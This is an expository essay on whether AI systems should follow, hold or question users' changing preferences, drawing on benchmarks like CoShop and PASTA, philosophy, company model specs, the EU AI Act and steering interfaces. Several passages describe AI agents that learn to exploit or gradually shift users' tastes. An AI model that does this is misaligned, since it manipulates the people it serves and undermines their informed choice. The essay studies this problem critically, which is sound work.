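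CoShop is a benchmark built on this model. It has 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a hidden target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. In the clothing catalogue, a shopper starts with preferences about roughly four of the 37 features that apply to the target. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the target from those five, using whatever preferences the conversation has helped to form.

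Saracay and colleagues tested five language models. The highest success rate in any catalogue was 56%, which GPT-5.2 reached for clothes, but the same model succeeded only 21% of the time for films and 6% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all of a shopper's preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them, so poor searching was not the main cause of the failures.

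The transcripts suggest why. None of the models explained technical features unprompted, so shoppers never formed preferences that depended on such explanations. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When models showed examples, they often described only the features the shopper already cared about. GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones. Newer models have replaced all five, so the 56% ceiling may be out of date.

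Some of the failures may come from the simulation. A second language model identified which features an agent's questions referred to, and it was right 74% of the time. The researchers also inferred which features each shopper would need help with from a real customer's past purchases or ratings, rather than by asking the customer. Picking a different sweater counts as a failure even if the shopper would have been just as happy with it.

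CoPref makes two simplifications that matter more here: a single example or explanation is enough to form a preference, and a preference never changes once formed. The hidden target also fixes in advance what each preference will be, so although the paper describes users as constructing preferences, its simulated users discover answers that already exist. In this model, a shopper who is shown red sweaters might discover that she wants a blue one, but seeing them can't make her want red.

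*AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, does include changes of mind, but its designers script them. Some simulated shoppers ask for something the shop doesn't have, then switch to an available option if the agent can't find it, which resembles settling. The benchmark can measure how well an agent copes when a shopper settles, but it can't measure when real shoppers would settle or whether they would be content afterwards.

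### Google's PASTA

PASTA, an image agent from Google, applies the same approach to creative work (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*). The user types a short prompt, and a language model writes 25 more detailed versions of it. PASTA selects four, and an image model makes four pictures from each. The user sees the 16 pictures in four columns and picks one, and PASTA uses that choice to select the next four prompts. This repeats for five turns.

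To train PASTA, Nabati and colleagues collected over 7,000 of these five-turn sessions from about 100 paid raters. From these sessions and public data on which images people prefer, they built a simulated user with two parts. One part predicts how much a user will like a set of images, and the other predicts which column they will pick. The simulation sorts people into types, such as those who like pictures of animals or of food. Its accuracy stopped improving at around 16 types, and it predicted about 70% of the raters' choices correctly. The researchers then used it to generate more than 30,000 simulated sessions.

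Raters tested three versions of PASTA by saying whether each turn's images were better or worse than the previous turn's. The version trained only on simulated sessions did slightly worse than an untrained Gemini model. The version trained on real sessions did better than Gemini, and the one trained on both did best. Simulated users were therefore a useful supplement to real ones but not a replacement.

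*A collaborative approach to image generation* (Tennenholtz and Boutilier, 2025), Google's later account, differs from the paper on two points. It reports that training on real sessions alone did not beat the untrained model, and that 85% of raters preferred PASTA's final images. The paper instead reports an "85% relative improvement", which could mean a smaller majority. If raters always had to choose between the two systems and the figure compares their shares of the votes, PASTA won by about 65% to 35%. When the researchers switched to a different image model without retraining PASTA, the relative improvement was 20%.

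PASTA's simulated users keep the same taste for the whole session. How much they like an image depends on their type and their first prompt, not on what they have seen since. The simulation also assumes that people's choices follow directly from their preferences. Nabati and colleagues acknowledge that earlier turns and an image's position can affect real choices, but say the simpler assumption worked well in practice.

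A similar assumption underlies the instructions to the real raters, who were asked to pick the column with the best image for their original intent. After several rounds of pictures, a rater may no longer remember that intent accurately, just as participants in the biased-writing experiments seem to have forgotten their earlier opinions. As in the DeepDrummer experiment, the comparison with an untrained system shows that PASTA's advantage doesn't come from picking alone. Part of the advantage could still come from PASTA being better than the untrained system at changing what people like.

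### What simulated users can't test

A simulated user changes in whatever way its designers have specified, so a test with one can't show whether people change in that way.

| Simulation | How preferences change | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Saracay and colleagues' shoppers | They become more complete but never reverse | Whether an agent's examples lead people to want something else |
| *AcCoRD*'s shoppers | They follow a script | When people settle, and whether they are content afterwards |
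| Nabati and colleagues' image users | They stay the same all session | Whether picking images changes taste |
| Wei and colleagues' image users | They move towards the average output | Whether people tire of a common style |

The rule for how simulated users' tastes change also affects what an agent learns. If their tastes are fixed, the agent can't raise its score by changing them, so training doesn't reward it for trying. This is a partial safeguard, but the agent may still change real users' tastes by accident, and the simulation wouldn't show it. If simulated users' tastes do shift, the agent can learn to exploit the shift, as a system that pushes style B does.

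Failures in a simulation can be more informative than successes. Saracay and colleagues point out that the simulated shoppers in CoShop are easier to help than real people, since they need only one good explanation and never change their minds. An agent that can't help these shoppers will probably struggle with people too, but an agent that scored 95% on CoShop might still do badly with someone whose preferences change.

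Researchers could make simulations more realistic by estimating the rules of preference change from data. Carroll and colleagues outline a method that learns the reward functions of many different people and tracks how people move from one function to another. This assumes that two people in the same condition will tend to change in the same way. Randomised experiments would help because they can separate a system's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. For example, researchers could estimate the drift rate β by randomly assigning people to generators with different styles and measuring their tastes before and after.

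Until such estimates exist, researchers can at least compare agents on two groups of simulated users, one that grows to like what it sees and one that tires of it. If the same agent does better with both groups, the result is less likely to depend on a guess about how tastes change.

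## Whether systems should follow, hold or question a changed preference

A developer who could predict exactly how a person's taste would change would still have to decide what the system should do about it. The five main positions on this lead to different responses to the jazz evening organiser, who asked for a muted photograph and an hour later wants a bright illustration.

| Position | What the system does |
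|---|---|
| Follow the latest instruction | Finishes the bright illustration |
| Hold to the original brief | Keeps making muted photographs until she withdraws the brief |
| Show the change and ask | Puts a good muted photograph beside the illustration and asks which she wants |
| Limit the system's own influence | Offers a balanced range of styles from the start and adds no style of its own |
| Help her form a preference she endorses | Helps her think about what the poster is for and why her taste changed |

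### Follow the latest instruction

The organiser knows her taste better than the system does, and she knows more about the options at the end of the hour than at the start. If she has discovered that she likes flat illustration, or if her first request described her wish badly, her latest instruction is the best guide to what she wants. To overrule her, a system would need good evidence that her new wish was a mistake, which one person's history seldom provides.

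However, the system may have helped to create the preference it is satisfying. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that in such cases, satisfying revealed preferences "shapes people rather than serving them". If an image model made every poster bright, the organiser could eventually stop objecting, and her acceptance would then be counted as a success.

The philosopher Jon Elster made a related objection to judging societies by how well they satisfy people's wants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If people stop wanting what they can't have, their contentment is poor evidence that they have been treated well. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person intending it, so he distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less.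 He also distinguishes it from learning.

One sign of learning is that the new preference survives a return to the old circumstances. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life. If they prefer the country again as soon as they move back, they have probably adapted to wherever they live, but if they still prefer the city, they may have learned something by trying both. The test for settling, offering the organiser a good muted photograph, works the same way.

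Elster's work also suggests a way to defend following the latest instruction. He argues that if someone is free to have a thing and equally free not to have it, necessity can't explain why she wants it. A system could therefore follow the organiser's new wish as long as it could still give her a good muted photograph. This would rule out settling as the reason for the change, but not a choice effect or system influence, since she could grow fond of a bright poster even with every alternative available.

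### Hold to the original brief

The organiser wrote her brief before she saw any of the session's images, so those images can't have influenced it. People sometimes want to be held to an earlier decision for this reason. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. An organiser who knows she gets carried away by glossy pictures might ask a system to refuse her requests for them. Others, such as a venue that has agreed to display a muted poster, may also be relying on the brief.

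L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps explain why an early brief can deserve little authority. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Someone who has never tasted a durian, for example, can't know from a description what it is like. Other experiences, such as becoming a parent, can also change what a person cares about most. In both cases, people have to choose before they know how the result will seem to them.

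For the organiser, seeing a flat illustration done well is closer to tasting a durian than to becoming a parent. Her brief ranked photographs above a style she couldn't yet picture, so holding her to it would favour her less informed judgement. Supporters of the original brief could reply that the system should hold her only to the choices she marked as firm, and let her cancel them at any time. But a commitment she can cancel with one click does little to protect her from being carried away.

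The system could also give some weight to both versions of her taste. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should decide by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. In the earlier three-round example, muted posters earned 15 points by either taste, while bright ones earned 6 by her original taste and 27 by her changed taste. If her original taste has weight w and her changed taste has the rest, the bright posters score

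6w + 27(1 − w) = 27 − 21w

This is more than 15 whenever w is below 4/7, or about 57%. Equal weights would therefore favour the bright posters.

Pettigrew doesn't prescribe one set of weights for everyone. He argues that people can owe something to their past selves, particularly when they benefit from sacrifices those selves made. On that view, an idea the organiser had an hour ago counts for little, but the ten years she spent building a serious jazz night might count for more. His theory is meant for people deciding about their own lives, and a company that chose w for its users would be making part of those decisions for them.

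### Show the change and ask

Asking the organiser leaves the decision with her and provides evidence about what happened. If the system shows the illustration beside her original words and a good muted photograph, her answer can reveal whether she had only settled for the illustration. Such evidence would also be useful for training. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines unstable moral judgements, distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It suggests weighting feedback differently when people have really changed their minds, and using methods that tolerate noise when their answers vary at random. To choose between these approaches, developers need to know why the answers changed.

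Questions also take time, so a system that asked after every revision would be tiresome. A simple rule is to ask when

pL > c

Here p is the chance that the user would want to reverse the change, L is how much she would lose if nobody asked, and c is the burden of answering the question. If there is a 20% chance that the organiser would go back to the photograph, and she would lose 5 points by not doing so, the expected loss is 1 point, so a question with a burden of half a point is worth asking.

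This rule can miss gradual change. Suppose each revision makes the poster slightly brighter, with an expected loss of 0.1 points. A system that compares each version only with the previous one will never prompt the user, because 0.1 is less than 0.5. But if the losses add up, the total reaches 0.6 after six revisions, so the system also needs to compare the current version with the original brief.

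Even if the system asks at a good time, the user's taste may already have shifted, and the question may prompt her to make up a preference on the spot. Showing her an alternative should help more than a general warning, since warnings about bias did not reduce the shift in the writing experiments. But the alternative has to be good. If the system has spent an hour refining the illustration and ten seconds on the photograph, she will probably choose the illustration regardless of her taste.

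### Limit the system's own influence

The positions so far deal with a change after it has happened. Developers could instead try to make the system less likely to cause one, without needing to know which taste is better for the organiser. For example, they could stop it from adding "warm" to her prompts and have it show her a range of styles wherever her request leaves the choice open.

A neutral selection is hard to define. If a user asks for a muted photograph and the system shows two muted photographs and two bright illustrations, half the pictures don't match the request. If it shows four muted photographs, the user may never discover that they like illustration. Kanwal and Tran's proposed limit on influence also needs a baseline that is hard to define, and a strict limit would restrict discovery.

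Developers can still avoid pushing all users towards the same style. They could choose not to reward a model for changing users' tastes, and could randomly vary the details that users leave open, so that one organiser might see mostly warm colours and another mostly cool ones. The system could still influence each organiser.

### Help the user form a preference she endorses

The most ambitious position is that a system should help people reach preferences they would approve of after thinking about how those preferences arose. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an induced preference differs from the flourishing that comes from an informed, reflectively endorsed and revisable commitment. Being able to revise the commitment matters because an AI could pursue someone's stated objective while gradually making that objective harder to change. The organiser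 might approve of her illustration today, but if every later poster has to match it, she could lose the chance to reconsider.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that it can be rational to try to change your own taste. She discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music more than she does. The student can't yet fully grasp why the music is worth hearing, so she acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that she expects to understand better once she has changed.

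This gives a principled reason to treat two identical changes of taste differently. Suppose one organiser says that designers she admires love flat illustration and that she would like to learn to appreciate it too. She is asking for her taste to change, so it makes sense to judge the result by the standard she ends up with. Another organiser only asks for a poster and comes to like the same style along the way. She may be glad of the change, but she didn't seek it or ask the system to cause it.

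In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people reflect on their values in conversation with a language model, which uses what they say to refine how an AI agent should act. The paper cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after thinking about trade-offs. But stability alone doesn't show that a preference is worth endorsing, since a system could also induce a stable one.

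Most people who want a poster do not want a long conversation about their values, and a system that leads such a conversation can also steer their judgement. Asking "Does this still look serious enough?" suggests that something is wrong. Asking who needs to notice the poster, and from how far away, helps the organiser judge both styles without favouring either. Supporters of this position could also match the number of questions to the stakes, asking one for a poster and more for a visual identity that a club will use for ten years.

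### The circularity problem

If an hour with the system has changed the organiser's taste, she will judge the change by her new taste, so she may approve of it only because it happened. Paul describes an extreme version, in which someone has to decide whether to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they are judging as vampires, so it is unclear how much their advice should count for someone who is still human.

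Going by what the organiser wanted earlier doesn't solve the problem, because she had never seen the style done well. Imagining what she would think if no system had influenced her doesn't help either. She might know nothing about flat illustration, or she might have picked up her taste from other posters, which had influences of their own.

A calculation shows how little her approval may reveal. Suppose it is equally likely that she discovered her new taste or that a stream of bright pictures wore her down. Suppose also that 90% of people approve of the change in the first case and 80% in the second. If she approves, the chance that she made a discovery is

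0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

Her approval has raised the probability from 50% to 53%. It would be stronger evidence if people who had been worn down were less likely to approve, and telling them what the system did might have that effect. If learning that the system had brightened every image lowered approval among these people to 30%, while approval among the others stayed at 90%, her approval would raise the probability to 75%. These numbers are invented, but such information can matter, as it seemed to when people in the exercise-message study learned how each message had been made.

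Researchers could also test how informative approval is across a group by randomly assigning people systems that favour bright or muted posters. If each group's tastes shifted towards its system's style and both groups approved equally, their approval would be weak evidence of which style suited them. This would not prove that any particular person was wrong to approve.

Knowing exactly how a taste arose doesn't remove the circularity, because the person still evaluates that history with her new taste. But the same is true of Callard's music student, and few people would conclude that nobody should learn to love music. A more reasonable approach is to consider approval together with facts that don't depend on the new taste, such as whether the organiser knew what the system was doing, could have stopped it, and could still get a good muted photograph.

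### Moving beyond the user's preferences

Some researchers argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, or at least not the whole of it. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose judging the whole course of a collaboration instead of one response at a time. They drew on a workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from machine learning and the social sciences. Their proposal is interactive because the value of each action depends on what has already happened. It is complementary because the person and the AI should achieve more together than either could alone:

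r(person and AI) > max[r(person alone), r(AI alone)]

Here r is the value of what the person and the AI do, given the history of their work together. Chen and colleagues note that an action people prefer at the time can lead to a worse outcome, for example by making them rely too much on the AI. A clarifying question may be less welcome when it is asked but improve the later work. In programming, Chen and colleagues would judge the collaboration by whether it produces correct, maintainable code under proper human oversight, rather than by how often people accept the AI's suggestions.

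A poster has fewer independent tests of quality. Suppose the organiser would score a poster made by hand at 4 and one made entirely by the AI at 5, whether she used her original or final taste. She would score the poster they make together at 8 by her final taste but only 4 by her original one, so the collaboration would be complementary only by her final taste. Taking the history into account allows r to depend on how her taste changed, but someone still has to decide how the change should affect r.

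Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should not be aligned to preferences at all. They point out that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score can hide values a person can't weigh against each other. They propose that an AI with a narrow purpose should instead meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. In their view, the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

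A system that follows this approach would take into account why the organiser asked for a muted photograph. If she wanted the evening to look serious, a serious-looking illustration would serve that purpose even though she asked for a photograph. A cheerful cartoon would not, even if she had come to like it, and a good designer would probably tell her so. The reasons people give are not fully reliable either, since participants in choice blindness experiments readily defended choices they had not made.

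This approach offers a way to choose among the five positions but doesn't replace them, because a good assistant would also need to know when to follow a client's change of mind. A production artist working to an approved brief should usually hold to it unless the client changes it, while a partner in early sketching should follow new ideas freely. However, these conventions developed among people who produce a few sketches a day, and they may not suit a system that can show hundreds of images in an hour.

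### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The revision is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation. Another is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

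*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it does not want a model to follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should follow instructions, but it may also ask questions, mention consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect. The final choice is the user's, so the model must not treat its own prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision.

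OpenAI's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email is fairly easy, because there is a single decision and an obvious reason to pause before making it. The organiser's change of taste is spread over dozens of small choices, none of which she is likely to regret. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

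The Model Spec also has a new section on using memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or high-stakes, the model should state its assumption or ask. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

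These rules could have an odd result in a poster session. If the organiser types "make it brighter", her new instruction replaces the old one. But if she only clicks on brighter pictures, the model has merely inferred her new taste, and "muted" is still her latest explicit instruction. Read literally, the rules would have the model favour the muted poster, or at least ask her. The section says that remembered information may be out of date, but gradual influence is a different problem, because a model can have an up-to-date record of a taste that it helped to change.

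In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond a person's immediate request to their deeper goals and unstated standards, while respecting their right to make their own life decisions. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. Anthropic also tells Claude not to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and to consider whether people who rely on it would, on reflection, endorse doing so.

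Anthropic prohibits Claude from manipulating people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. As a test, it says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test works best for influence that Claude is aware of. A tendency to suggest warm colours, for example, exploits no particular weakness, and Claude might be comfortable disclosing it if it noticed. The appeal to reflection is also subject to the circularity problem.

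Both companies reject manipulation and leave decisions to the user, but neither company's rules specify whether a model should follow a person's earlier or later taste when the model's own ordinary, well-meant suggestions have gradually changed it.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic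 situation, also with conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

A company can't escape the ban just by showing it didn't intend harm, because the ban covers effects as well as aims. The Act's introductory text says that harm can accumulate over time, so slow influence is not automatically exempt. It adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

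The change in the organiser's taste would almost certainly fall outside the ban. A bright default style is not normally a deceptive technique, and a poster she would not otherwise have chosen does her no significant harm. Even a large shift in the tastes of millions of users would be hard to fit into the ban if each person was harmed very little. The law would be more relevant if a system used false claims to talk a vulnerable person into an expensive purchase. The law targets harmful decisions and doesn't give people a general right to have their preferences left alone.

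### Interfaces that put the positions into practice

Some researchers have built interfaces that make changes of preference easier to see or express. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns parts of a prompt into controls. In the paper's example, Alice is writing a blog post comparing two phones. The word "funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a number she can raise or lower, and a request for a table becomes an on-off switch. She can click on a control to see which words in the draft it affected, and a diagram keeps earlier drafts with their settings.

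In a 12-person study, participants reached specified preferences more precisely with this method than with prompts alone, and they found it more controllable. Like other fixed-target tests, the result shows that people can steer better when they know what they are aiming for. The record of settings could also help someone whose aim changes, because she can see which settings she changed and return to an earlier version.

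But the record doesn't show where a preference came from. At the start of the example, Alice is unsure about the style, so she asks the system to enrich her prompt. It adds "funny", and she keeps it. The slider then displays "funny" just as it would if she had thought of it herself. An interface meant to limit or reveal the system's influence would need to mark which words the system added.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gives people sliders for qualities they haven't named. It generates 30 versions of a text from the same prompt and records the model's internal activations for each. It then finds up to three directions in which these activations differ most, and a second model labels each direction, for example as "Formality" or "Vividness". Moving a slider pushes the activations in that direction, much as the steering vector did in the AI companionship trial.

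Sixteen people each revised five texts with DimSteer and the same five with ordinary prompts. Before each task, they wrote down what they intended to change. With DimSteer, they then had to use sliders instead of typing revision requests.

| | Prompts | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Median effort, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Median success, from 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
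| People who felt more in control with it | 7 | 9 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. Some of these cases look like unstated wishes. One participant wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as "what I meant". Others look more like discovery or system influence. A participant who was unsure what to ask for chose "Vividness" and "Sensory" after seeing them on screen. The study can't show whether these participants found a preference they already had or adopted one that the interface suggested.

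The sliders also depend on how the model's outputs vary. If a model wrote every version in the same cheerful tone, DimSteer would probably not offer a slider for cheerfulness. In an earlier test of the method, the two main directions for each prompt covered only about 44% of the kinds of change that people had asked for. Users can add their own sliders, and five of the 16 did, but they have to know what is missing.

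A finished-looking result can also stop people from thinking of alternatives. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at AI-generated software interfaces, such as an event planner, and said what they would keep or change. They requested 332 changes, but they may have made some of these requests only because the researchers asked, so the number doesn't show how many changes they wanted beforehand. Several said the polished appearance had discouraged them from considering changes, and one said that after seeing a version, "my thinking converged on it". A rough sketch might therefore leave the organiser freer to imagine another poster than a glossy first draft would.

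Kim and colleagues then built a prototype that asks for people's preferences in different ways. It can begin with a question, show a sketch, offer several versions or mark a part of the screen that the user could change. It can also vary how often, how noticeably and how insistently it asks. In a study with 12 people, responses to these techniques varied more from person to person than from task to task. Three people then used the prototype for three days, and their preferences for how to be asked became clearer. This suggests a system could keep a profile of how each user likes to be asked, although three people are too few to show that such profiles would stay accurate.

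A profile of this kind could make the system's questions less tiresome, but it could also hide changes in the organiser's preferences. If she usually dismisses questions, the system will learn to ask fewer and so have fewer chances to detect a shift in her taste. It could avoid this by still asking occasionally when the poster has moved far from her brief.

People may also want ways to respond that these interfaces do not offer. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers kept diaries of times when a language model's response didn't fit what they needed, and then, in workshops, designed ways to deal with such problems. Their ideas included sliders for adjusting the model and maps for understanding its behaviour, but some also wanted to be able to choose not to engage with it. For the organiser, that could mean closing the program for a day and looking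 at the poster again before she decides.
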